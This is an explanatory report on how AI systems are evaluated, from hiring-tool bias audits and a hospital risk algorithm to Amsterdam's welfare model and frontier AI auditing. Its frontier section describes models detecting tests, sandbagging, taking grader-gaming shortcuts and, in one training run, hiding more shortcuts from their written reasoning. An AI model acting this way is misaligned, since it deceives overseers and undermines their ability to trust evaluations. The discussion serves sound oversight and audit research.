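The published audits were suspiciously good, with only 9 of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Some auditors told a companion study's researchers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues think lawyers may advise clients not to post, since a fine of at most $1,500 a day may worry them less than giving evidence to the EEOC or plaintiffs. They can't prove that employers are hiding bad results, but one employer did take down a report with ratios below 0.8 before their study began.

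Gerchick and colleagues later gathered the 116 audits they could find up to November 2024, and 53 percent contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This is less of a conflict than it seems, because a single report can contain dozens of ratios and one low ratio puts an audit in the 53 percent.

A bigger problem was missing data. In 83 percent of the audits, the tool had evaluated some applicants whose race or sex the auditor didn't know, and the ratios omit them. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the most extreme selection rates possible if all the unknown applicants belonged to one group. In the earlier example, 40 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men advanced. If there were also 50 applicants of unknown sex, and all were women who did not advance, the women's rate would be 40 / 150, or 27 percent, and their impact ratio would fall to 0.53. If all 50 were women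 who advanced, the rate would be 90 / 150, or 60 percent, and the ratio would rise to 1.2.

On this calculation, 70 percent of the published ratios could really be below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues accept that the assumption is extreme. When they instead spread the unknown applicants across groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the figure fell to 28 percent. That still leaves too much uncertainty to support one vendor's claim that its audit ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases".

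#### Enforcement

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called this system "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the evidence. Of the test calls state auditors made to the city's hotline, 75 percent never reached the department. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. City staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

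The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. It also has a bigger budget and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission with a reputation for aggressive enforcement. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), an alert from the law firm WilmerHale, tells companies to inventory their automated hiring tools now. At the federal level, however, Burrows writes that the Trump administration is attacking the disparate-impact protections that give the four-fifths rule its legal importance. Employers who fear federal action less might be more willing to post bad results, but they would also have less reason to fix the tools.

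### The health-risk algorithm of 2019

Local Law 144 audits compare a system's outputs with each other, using the selection rates of different groups. A study of American hospitals shows that an evaluator can find much more by comparing outputs with the condition of the people concerned.

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra attention, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are limited, so hospitals use software to rank patients by risk. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used commercial product at one large academic hospital. Patients above the 97th percentile of risk automatically qualified for consideration. The software did not use race as an input.

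The researchers had each patient's risk score and medical records, so they could compare how ill people with the same score were. Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 26 percent more chronic conditions. They also had worse results on measurements such as blood pressure and blood sugar control, which matters because people who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses.

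The cause was the prediction target. The developers wanted to find the patients who most needed care, and they trained the model to predict how much each patient would cost. Need and cost usually go together, since sick people need expensive treatment. But Black patients cost the health system less than equally sick White patients, partly because they had less access to care. The model learned this difference correctly and so ranked Black patients as lower risk.

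Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until patients at the threshold were equally ill in both groups. This raised the share of Black patients among those who automatically qualified from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

This figure assumes that patients are selected by their actual illness, which a real model can only predict imperfectly. When the researchers trained new models on the hospital's data, Black patients made up 26.7 percent of the highest-risk group under a model that predicted chronic conditions, compared with 14.1 percent under one that predicted cost. That gain is smaller, but it came from changing the target alone. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on national data and worked with the researchers on a target that combined health and cost, which reduced the researchers'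 measure of bias by 84 percent.

The fault lay in problem formulation and could have arisen without mishandled data or bad code. An ordinary output test that treated cost as the right answer would have missed it, because the model predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients.

A process evaluator who read the design documents could have seen that the target was cost, and one who knew about unequal access to care might have objected. But cost was a common and convenient choice across the industry, and managers could have disputed an objection based only on suspicion. Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault, and its size, by examining a measure of health that the developers hadn't used as their target. The bank could similarly check whether borrowers who repaid on time had skipped meals to do it.

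### The case for measuring effects, and the obstacles

In 2025 two groups argued that evaluators should make this kind of work routine. Jabbour and colleagues want evaluations organised around outcomes instead of models. They argue that models change constantly and that test accuracy may not match users' priorities. For a diagnostic tool, they would add measures such as how often patients return to hospital and how much money the tool saves. They also advise policymakers to concentrate on outcomes and social impacts rather than model design.

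*Reality Check* objects that benchmarks miss how people interpret AI outputs and act on them, and it sorts methods by the questions they can answer. A benchmark can show how often a system gives the most accurate answer, while it takes programme evaluation, the method used for public policies, to learn whether AI assistants improve the quality of work. The paper proposes shared testing hubs staffed from universities, industry and civil society, with members of the public taking part in field tests and red teaming. Stakeholders would first help to set out what the system is supposed to change and what would happen otherwise. (Who should write the measures themselves is a separate dispute.)

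*Reality Check* is a position paper that argues mainly from the known weaknesses of benchmarks. The hospital study is stronger evidence for the same conclusion, because the conventional test and the health data led to different conclusions about the same system. The study's conditions were unusual, however, in that the researchers had scores, costs and medical records for the same people.

Most evaluators have far less access than this. Employers in New York usually lease their hiring tools from vendors, and Wright and colleagues note that neither the employer nor its auditor typically has access to the training data or the tool's inner workings. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the city's rules leave auditors to work out how to gain access, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Even an employer that wants to share everything may not know its applicants'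 race, because many decline to give it.

Delay is a problem even with perfect access. The bank needs two years to learn whether a borrower has defaulted by its definition, and it may have replaced the model by then. Gerchick and colleagues had a similar problem comparing audits of the same tools from 2023 and 2024. Without version numbers, they couldn't tell whether a ratio had changed because the software or the applicants were different. Jabbour and colleagues are right that a question about outcomes stays relevant when the model changes, but evaluators have to answer it again each time.

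It can also be hard to tell what caused an effect. A job applicant may go through one company's CV screener, another's video interview and two human recruiters before being rejected. An audit of the screener alone can't show how much it contributed to the rejection, and a study of rejected applicants' later earnings can't separate the screener's effect from the recruiters' unless someone varied one while holding the other constant. Companies constantly run such experiments to improve their products, but an outside evaluator can rarely require one.

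*Reality Check* acknowledges that surveys and long periods of observation cost more than reusing existing data, and that field tests need protections for participants. It also acknowledges that results from even thousands of participants don't automatically support conclusions about the economy or democracy.

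## Assessing process and outcome together, and whether one predicts the other

The bank may need years to learn how its loan system affects applicants, but its files and staff are available now. Kim and colleagues have published a detailed method for using evidence of both process and outcome. It consists of a chart of responsibilities, interview questions for each role, a scoring rubric with separate rows for process and outcome, and a template for the final report. In this rubric, "outcome" mostly means stage results.

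### From interviews to ratings

The evaluator first finds the people who fill each of the six roles, from leaders to affected people. The evaluator then makes a responsibility assignment matrix, a chart that project managers often use. Its rows are the roles, its columns are the lifecycle stages, and each cell records how involved that role was in that stage. At the bank, the data scientists would have most of the responsibility for modelling, and the head of consumer lending would have most of it for deciding to build the system. The chart helps the evaluator decide whom to question most closely about each stage. It may also show that nobody was responsible for a stage such as monitoring.

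In the interviews, people in every role explain what someone in their position should consider at each stage and what they would now do differently. Other questions depend on the role. Leaders describe the non-AI alternatives they considered and what would make them shut the system down. Developers explain how they dealt with missing values, and deployers explain how they would know when to withdraw a model. Loan officers describe how they use the score to decide.

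The protocol has ten main questions for leaders and only two for affected people: how the model could affect them, and what part they play in assessing its effects. Kim and colleagues kept the two questions general because affected people may know less about the model.

The evaluator rates the process from interviews, and also collects the data, source code, models and any documentation to rate the outcome. The two kinds of evidence can conflict, for example when a developer describes a careful cleaning procedure but the dataset is full of impossible incomes.

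The rubric, which Kim and colleagues call a maturity matrix, covers 41 topics, from data sharing to guidance for end-users. The evaluator rates each topic once for process and once for outcome, which makes 82 ratings. Here is one pair of rows in paraphrase, on whether the team considered alternatives before it started building:

| Rating | Process: how the team looked for alternatives | Outcome: whether AI is the better choice |
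|---|---|---|
| 1, Lagging | It considered neither the existing approach nor any simpler one without AI | There is no reason to think AI would beat the existing approach in any relevant respect |
| 2, Basic | It used the existing approach as a baseline | There is some reason to think AI would beat the existing approach in all key respects, such as speed and scale |
| 3, Intermediate | It also looked at some simple non-AI alternatives, in limited depth | There is strong reason to think AI would beat the existing approach, and some reason to think it would beat simple alternatives |
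| 4, Industry-Leading | It explored enough non-AI alternatives in great depth | There is strong reason to think AI would beat both |

Suppose the bank's team spends two months comparing its proposed model with having loan officers either read every file or fill in a one-page checklist of debts and missed payments. The team studies both alternatives in depth and works out what a model could add, which earns a 4 for process. It finds that the model is faster than officers reading every file and slightly better at spotting future defaulters, but no better than the checklist. The outcome rating is therefore 2, because the bank has a weak case for using AI despite the team's careful work.

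### The overall grade

The evaluator then grades each group of stages, and the lowest of those grades becomes the grade for the whole system. The grades also run from 1 to 4, but they don't mean the same as the ratings:

- **Grade 1:** the evaluator lacked the access needed to rate at least one row.
- **Grade 2:** at least one row is Lagging.
- **Grade 3:** no row is Lagging, but at least one is Basic.
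- **Grade 4:** every row is Intermediate or better.

If the bank's early stages scored 2 for alternatives and no lower than that on anything else, they would get grade 3. But if nobody at the bank considered effects outside it, such as what happens to refused applicants, the process rating for external impact would be Lagging, and the whole system would get grade 2 even if every other row were Industry-Leading.

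This rule stops the bank from using good documentation to make up for neglecting applicants. It is also very coarse, because a system with one Lagging row gets the same grade as a system with 82. Every row counts equally, so missing documentation lowers the grade as much as a serious unaddressed harm. Readers can tell these cases apart by checking the individual ratings, which the final report lists along with the steps needed to reach the next level.

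The rule on access is easier to exploit. If the bank expected a Lagging rating for its test results, it could withhold them and get grade 1 instead. Readers would then know that the bank had refused access, but wouldn't learn about the fault.

Many ratings also depend on phrases such as "sufficient number" and "great depth", and Kim and colleagues report no test of whether two evaluators would choose the same rating. The published wording is wrong in at least one place. The outcome rows on stakeholder engagement for the earliest stages and for testing give the top rating when all of the stakeholders' input "has not been incorporated". This must be a copying slip, since the matching row for deployment is worded correctly.

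### Two pilots and six expert interviews

Kim and colleagues tried their framework on two real systems, which is more testing than most tools for responsible AI receive. One system tagged business documents at a private firm with more than 1,000 employees. The firm had already withdrawn it, and the researchers interviewed four staff members who had worked on it. The other system was for allocating housing assistance at a public agency, which was still testing it. The researchers interviewed seven people there, three of them end-users.

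At the private firm, a leader said the project began because the business was eager to show that it was doing something with AI, although there was little evidence that the tool was technically feasible. A designer said the team had ended up "building something that no one was asking for" because it hadn't properly consulted the tool's intended users. At the housing agency, an end-user wanted to know how the model affected people further down the line but had no way to find out.

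Both projects had also lost knowledge when people left. Three successive teams had worked on the housing tool, and some interviewees struggled to answer questions about work from long ago. Kim and colleagues conclude that an organisation that can afford only one evaluation should probably have it early, while still deciding whether to build anything.

A good consultant might have found the same problems without the matrix. Kim and colleagues accept that one-off audits can do this, but argue that a standard method also makes systems comparable. They used the document-tagging project to design the matrix, so only the housing tool came close to being a fresh test.

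The six outside experts came mostly from banks and carmakers, and judged the framework after a ten-minute presentation. They generally found it clear and complete, and one particularly liked having process and outcome side by side, since people in the field often argue about which to examine. Another could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance. Some also complained that the framework was too high-level and suited general-purpose AI less well.

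The biggest limitation is that the researchers collected no datasets, performance records or documents from either organisation. The outcome half of the matrix is supposed to be based on such material, so they never properly tested it. Under a strict reading of their own rules, both systems would get grade 1 for inadequate access.

They interviewed no affected people either. One end-user at the housing agency doubted that people in need of housing would understand the questions "at all", and no one has tested this.

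Part of the funding came from NIST, and part came through a Carnegie Mellon centre sponsored by PwC, an accounting firm that sells assurance services and could profit from a market for third-party AI assurance. Nothing in the paper suggests that PwC influenced the findings, and Kim and colleagues openly acknowledge the weaknesses of their tests. A trial by researchers with no link to the framework or the industry would still be more convincing.

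### Singapore's AI Verify

Singapore's government launched AI Verify in 2022 and released it as open-source software a year later. It combines a process checklist with automated technical tests, organised around eleven principles such as transparency, fairness and human oversight. A company's staff complete the checklist by answering questions about how they work and citing documents as evidence. The software tests the model itself. It can compare error rates between groups, estimate which inputs most influenced a prediction, and distort the inputs to see whether accuracy holds up.

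At the bank, the resulting report might record that the team chose a fairness measure and wrote down its reasons, and then give the rates at which the model wrongly marks city and rural borrowers as likely defaulters. These rates depend less on the evaluator's judgement than a rating based on the words "strong reason" does. But the technical tests cover only fairness, explainability and robustness, so for the other principles readers rely on the company's answers and documents.

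The company also normally uses AI Verify to test its own system, and chooses the test data and the fairness measure. The Singapore authorities set no pass mark and don't guarantee that a tested system is free of bias. The kind of outsider Kim and colleagues want could in principle use AI Verify's tests to fill in some of the outcome rows.

### Whether good process leads to good outcomes

Kim and colleagues say they do not try to show that better process causes better outcomes. They rely on the widely accepted premise that how people design and govern a system shapes what it later does. This general premise is hard to dispute, given the effect of choosing cost as the target in the hospital algorithm. The claim that organisations with high process ratings will usually have better systems is much stronger.

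To test the stronger claim, one team could rate the process at a hundred organisations, and another team that hadn't seen the ratings could measure outcomes a year later. Even a close match might only mean that rich companies do well on both. Kim and colleagues think a full test of their framework would need a randomised study over several years, in which some organisations use it and others carry on as before, and they leave that to future work.

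Psychologists have studied whether people make better judgements when they must justify how they reached them (process accountability) or when they answer only for the results (outcome accountability). In most laboratory experiments, process accountability led to better judgements. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (De Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies in which this advantage depended on the task. Process accountability consistently helped when each clue added to or subtracted from the answer, as when every missed payment makes a loan a little riskier. The advantage did not extend to tasks in which the clues interact, as when a large debt is dangerous only for people with irregular incomes. De Langhe and colleagues explain that process accountability improves step-by-step analysis, which works for adding up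 clues, but does not improve people's ability to judge a case by its resemblance to ones they remember.

Other results are mixed. *How to improve project funding decisions* (Van Rinsum, 2020) reports better decisions under a process focus, with some qualification. Another study states its result in its title, *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use*.

#### The forecasting tournament

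A much larger and longer experiment ran in 2014 and 2015 in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a research agency of the US intelligence services. Over ten months, 1,850 people estimated probabilities for up to 137 political questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. The researchers compared three randomly assigned groups that had all taken the same 90-minute course in good forecasting practice. They judged one group on accuracy, one on process and one on an equal mix of the two.

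Half of the process score was based on habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often and linking to sources. The other half was based on trained forecasters' ratings of how useful each person's written reasoning was.

The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible one. Someone who gives 75 percent to an event that then happens scores (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125. For the averaged forecasts of each group, the mean scores were:

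| What the group answered for | Mean Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.28 |
| Equal mix | 0.30 |
| Process | 0.33 |

The gap between the accuracy and process groups grew over the season. The differences between individuals were smaller, and people judged on the mix did about as well as those judged on accuracy alone.

People judged on process wrote more persuasive explanations. Readers revised their forecasts after 10.6 percent of the process group's explanations, compared with 8.2 percent of the accuracy group's. But those revisions didn't improve readers' accuracy any more than revisions prompted by the other groups' explanations.

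In all three groups, forecasters who reported using the recommended practices were more accurate, but the group rewarded for process was the least accurate of the three. One possible reason is that its members worked on whatever raised their process scores and paid less attention to how events turned out. An AI company that needs a certificate has a similar incentive. Process ratings might therefore predict outcomes quite well until contracts or licences depend on them.

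#### From individuals to organisations

Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, give two reasons to doubt that the older laboratory findings apply to organisations. First, participants under process accountability usually didn't know what their evaluators considered a good procedure, so they had to think hard about what they could defend. Employees often know which procedure their managers want and can follow it without thinking, even if it is bad. Second, the experiments may have treated the process and outcome groups differently in a way that had nothing to do with process. People in the process group could often expect an interview about their reasoning, which may have made them feel respected, while people in the outcome group were sometimes just offered a bonus for correct answers.

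The tournament avoids some of these problems, because its participants knew the recommended practices and worked for months. But its conditions were unusually favorable to outcome accountability. Each forecaster learned the answers to about three questions a month, and those answers, such as whether a missile had been launched, were indisputable. The bank waits two years to learn each outcome and never learns the outcomes for applicants it refuses. Patil and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in health care, where results are often beyond a doctor's control but process measures at least track something the doctor can change.

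These experiments give a reason to be wary of rewarding process alone, and the tournament suggests that combining process and outcome measures need not reduce accuracy much. None of the experiments, however, involved an organisation building software or an outsider evaluating such an organisation.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019 the city of Amsterdam began developing Smart Check, a model that would screen new welfare applications and flag those worth investigating. Investigators can demand bank statements or turn up at an applicant's home, and they found nothing wrong in more than half of the applications they investigated. The city wanted fewer investigations and a higher share that were justified. It also knew about the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal, in which the national government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud.

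Journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* investigated the project with the city's cooperation. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, Amsterdam followed every piece of advice in the "Responsible AI playbook". The team chose a type of model whose predictions staff could explain. The model used 15 characteristics of each applicant and left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. The city assessed privacy and human rights, tested for bias, and consulted academics, data-protection officials and the consultancy Deloitte.

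#### The Participation Council's objection

The city also consulted its Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body of benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes three meetings, beginning in autumn 2021. The members' comments led the team to use fewer characteristics and to drop age. But they remained opposed to the project and stopped taking part after six months. In March 2022 they wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end. They added that only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent, so using an algorithm on applicants was disproportionate.

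The council asked the city to stop, but the city carried on. The project manager thought the council would never have agreed, because there was "too much emotion" in the group. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) later credited the council with "valuable input" on the design and use of the algorithm, which understates the council's objection.

Amsterdam might still do fairly well on the stakeholder rows of the maturity matrix, since it held meetings and changed the model in response. An Intermediate rating for process requires the team to have used most of the stakeholders' "useful and valid" input, so the rating depends heavily on whether the evaluator counts "don't build this" as valid input.

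#### Four measures of fairness

The team tried its first model on past applications, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants on four measures:

| Measure | What it counts | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Share of the whole group that the model flags | 34.6% | 53.0% |
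| False positive share | Share of the whole group that it flags wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | Share flagged among people who need no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate | Share of flagged people who need no investigation | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fare worse on the first three measures, but on the last, a flag is more likely to be a mistake if the applicant is Dutch. The city chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups.

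To close the gap, the team changed how much each past case counted in training. Cases worth investigating counted for less if the applicant had a non-Western nationality and for more if they had a Western one, and the team did the reverse for cases that needed no investigation. This nearly removed the difference on the city's chosen measure, but it widened the gap in the false discovery rate, and full-time parents became even more likely than non-parents to be wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports points out that some trade-off between the measures is mathematically unavoidable when groups differ in the share of applications that really need investigating.

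Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that equal treatment across nationalities could still hide unfair treatment of groups such as migrant women. But the internal tests looked good and also showed a 20 percent improvement in accuracy over caseworkers, and the city went ahead with a live pilot.

#### The pilot

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through Smart Check. It flagged more people than before instead of fewer, and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved a closer look. The bias had also changed direction. Women were now 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. In November 2023 the responsible city official ended the pilot. By the city's rough estimate, the project had cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

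The comparison with caseworkers is uncertain because two accounts differ on how applications were screened. The Pulitzer Center account says a person reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two directly. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the comparison must rely on the caseworkers' earlier record.

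An evaluator could have found fault with Smart Check's process before the pilot, even though the project looks like a clear case of good process and bad outcome. More than half of the past cases in the training data were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people. A cut-off that suited the training data was therefore likely to flag too many real applicants. Kim and colleagues' matrix has a row on whether the model matches the setting in which people will use it, and a strict evaluator could have given Amsterdam a low rating there. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed the excess of flags by raising the cut-off. The reversal of the bias was harder to explain, and probably nobody could have predicted it from the files. Hilde Weerts makes the general point in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*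 that you can only really determine discrimination after it has occurred.

The pilot was also part of the process. The city had decided to test the model for bias and effectiveness on real applications, found that it failed on both, and stopped, although the project manager wanted another year to improve it. A less careful city might have skipped the pilot and used the model for years. On this view the process worked, though real applicants were exposed to the model's mistakes during the pilot.

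Better test results would not have answered the council's objection that the city shouldn't profile welfare applicants at all. Legal safeguards may not satisfy benefit recipients either. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports that a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly increased their trust in AI decisions.

Bias remained after Amsterdam ended the project, because the city went back to its caseworkers, who by its own analysis were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The city has promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times.

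Smart Check's entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register includes little of this. The entry, titled *Researchworthiness* and last changed in September 2025, gives the model's status as "Out of use" but still lists more equal treatment and better accuracy than staff among its advantages.

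## Frontier AI: testing the model or examining the company

Amsterdam could learn a lot about Smart Check from one pilot because the model's only task was to flag welfare applications. A general-purpose model such as Claude or Gemini accepts almost any text and may return a poem, a diagnosis or a working computer program. Companies also run these models as agents, which use other software and can work for hours without human intervention. Researchers call the most capable general-purpose systems "frontier AI".

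### Why outcome tests are harder here

An evaluator can test the loan model on every kind of application the bank receives, but nobody can list everything people will ask a chatbot. Evaluators therefore test samples and have red teams look for the worst behaviour. The model may still be capable of worse than anything they find. If a red team spends three weeks failing to extract instructions for making a toxin, the model may be unable to give them, or the team may have missed the prompt that works. Users can also split a harmful project into innocent-looking requests and spread them over several accounts, so that each conversation would pass a test.

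Frontier systems also change quickly. The bank might use the same loan model for two years, but *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that findings about a frontier system can become misleading within days or weeks. A company can change a system's behavior without retraining the model, for instance by rewriting its standing instructions, loosening a filter or adding a tool. Some companies have updated a model during an outside evaluation, which invalidated the earlier results.

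A newer problem is that model outputs increasingly express suspicion of being in a test. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each reported more signs of this in a new model, and Anthropic said it makes real-world behaviour harder to predict. A model that behaves well because it detects signs of a test may behave differently with real users. It may also do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous skills, which researchers call sandbagging. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on both problems in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

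A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't necessarily behave differently. An evaluator can compare its behavior when it writes that it suspects a test with its behavior when it doesn't, but the scenarios that arouse suspicion are probably also the most contrived, so any difference would be hard to interpret. A model might also suspect a test without writing that it does.

### Google's misdirected penalty

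A case from Google shows how much the meaning of a test result can depend on how a company trained the model. In one common form of training, the model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Sometimes the model finds a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task. If the task is to write a sorting program, it might write code that recognises the grader's test lists and prints the expected answers. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and evaluators read it partly because it often shows that the model is about to take a shortcut.

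*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally covered the model's written reasoning, so the model could lose points for discussing a shortcut as well as for taking one. By the end of training, words associated with shortcuts appeared 61 percent less often, but the share of its shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

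An outside evaluator who saw only the 61 percent fall would probably report that the model had become more honest in its work. In fact it was taking more shortcuts. A passage from Google's safety report, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, says that signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent during the run. If that means 26 percent more shortcuts, the figures work out roughly like this for every 100 shortcuts at the start:

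| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

Unmentioned shortcuts quadruple, while mentioned ones fall by only a tenth. The 61 percent fall is much bigger because it counts words, and the model could use fewer of them without disclosing much less. The calculation is rough because the 26 percent figure also counts signs of shortcuts rather than actual shortcuts.

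In a comparable run after Google had hidden the model's thoughts, mentions of shortcuts stayed about the same, so the penalty was probably the cause. The run was small, and Google didn't use it for any production model.

Google's staff could see the problem in the model's outputs because they checked its solutions as well as its reasoning. An outside evaluator who knew about the penalty would know to check both and to distrust the reasoning as evidence. Policies and meeting minutes would not have revealed the penalty, since nobody had decided to penalise the reasoning. The evaluator would have needed the records of the training run. Similarly, if training had discouraged a model from writing that it suspected a test, a fall in such statements would not be good evidence that it suspected tests less often.

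### Examining the whole company

*Frontier AI Auditing*, which Miles Brundage and 47 co-authors published in January 2026, proposes that independent auditors examine the whole company as well as its models. Several co-authors work for organisations that evaluate frontier models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and might gain work if companies adopted the proposal.

They mainly argue that an auditor can be right about one part of a company and wrong about the company as a whole, which they call an abstraction error. A company usually has many models, so an auditor who approves the flagship product may know nothing about an internal research model with wider permissions. The auditor may also have tested settings that customers no longer get. A model that refuses dangerous requests in a chat window may still help with them as part of an agent that works through many small steps. The public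 product may be secure while the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, sit on a poorly protected server. A thief could then run the model without the company's safeguards.

Auditors would therefore examine the company's computing hardware and governance alongside its models. Hardware matters because a large amount of unexplained computing could point to a training run that the company hasn't disclosed. The audits would cover four categories of risk:

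- **Intentional misuse**, such as cyberattacks, fraud or work on biological weapons.
- **Unintended system behaviour**, such as an agent that permanently deletes critical files or pursues goals nobody gave it.
- **Information security**, such as the theft of weights or customers' data.
- **Emergent social phenomena**, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, or a chatbot's encouragement of self-harm.

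Brundage and colleagues compared these categories with the 300 most recent entries in a public database of AI incidents. The categories covered all the incidents that involved both frontier AI and very significant harm, but not the others. The proposal leaves out slower changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI.

Auditors would need information on how the company trains its models and uses its computers, plus risk assessments, incident reports and records of decisions. They would also interview staff to learn whether people follow the written rules. They would combine these methods, which the process evaluator at the bank also uses, with extensive tests of outputs. If a company refused access without a good reason, auditors would draw an unfavourable conclusion, a rule that Kim and colleagues' grading scheme does not include.

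### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor can be in their conclusions. The levels help readers distinguish a three-week test from a three-year investigation when both report "We found no serious problems." They don't rate safety, so an auditor could conclude at a high AAL that a company's safeguards are terrible.

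| Level | What the auditor gets | What the auditor could conclude | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks or more with several versions of a model, its written reasoning and some private documents | Standard tests found no sign that this system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Skills that take expert prompting to reveal, and gaps between paperwork and practice |
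| AAL-2, moderate | Months of work, partial access to the model's internals, samples of training logs, decision records and interviews across the company | The company's own test results hold up, and it followed its rules for this release | Problems outside the samples, secret training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years of access to all models, staff and processes, with continuous monitoring | The company has carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself, or collusion between several parties |
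| AAL-4, very high | Continuous access for several independent teams, tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even if it has been trying to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year. They called AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible. They thought heavy investment might make AAL-3 ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but they were unsure about both dates. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as the next goal for the leading companies. Their very uncertain cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for AAL-3 and AAL-4.

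An AAL-1 auditor could easily miss an error like Google's. The auditor reads the model's reasoning but relies on the company's statements about how it trained the model, and a company that doesn't know about an accidental penalty will sincerely say there wasn't one. An AAL-2 auditor would have a better chance of finding the error, but only if the sampled logs included the affected run.

At AAL-2, auditors would also begin to use the model's internals to help investigate sandbagging. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought models were at least a few months away from being able to undermine an audit through very sophisticated scheming. They accept that auditors will eventually have to guard against deception by models as well as by companies.

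### What companies have let outsiders see

At the start of 2026, most outside evaluators could do little more than an ordinary customer. They sent the model questions and read the answers, usually for a few weeks at most. A few organisations had more access. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists the deepest access its contributors knew of at any company: versions of a model that don't refuse harmful requests, the model's written reasoning, a limited set of internal documents, private assurances about particular claims, and one staff interview.

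METR, a non-profit evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. It saw the company's evidence and methods, and Brundage and colleagues count the review among the first AAL-1 audits. METR has also compared an unredacted safety document with the public version, so it could tell readers whether the company's redactions were reasonable. But Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside assessment of any frontier company's safety culture.

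Outside testing has since continued, at least for models' capabilities. The misuse assessment in Google's October 2026 report has separate sections on independent external testing for weapons-related risks, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

Access to the companies themselves has come more slowly. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, said they would welcome outside evaluators into their companies. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reports that a letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton listed conditions in response. Such an offer could lead to something like AAL-2, but only if the evaluators can see decision records and training logs and are free to publish what they find.

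The same month, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* objected that safety claims still relied entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they had selected. That overstates the problem, because government institutes in the US and Britain have also tested models before release, though these institutes depend on companies' cooperation too.

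### Secrecy, payment and the shortage of auditors

#### Confidentiality

Giving auditors deep access could expose trade secrets, and leaked model weights could be dangerous. Brundage and colleagues answer that companies in other industries already share such information safely. Before a merger, for example, a small team may study a rival's secrets in an isolated digital "clean room" without sharing them with colleagues who set prices. AI auditors could work on company premises with company laptops, and each could see only part of the sensitive material. The public would get a summary, along with the auditor's statement that the summary is fair.

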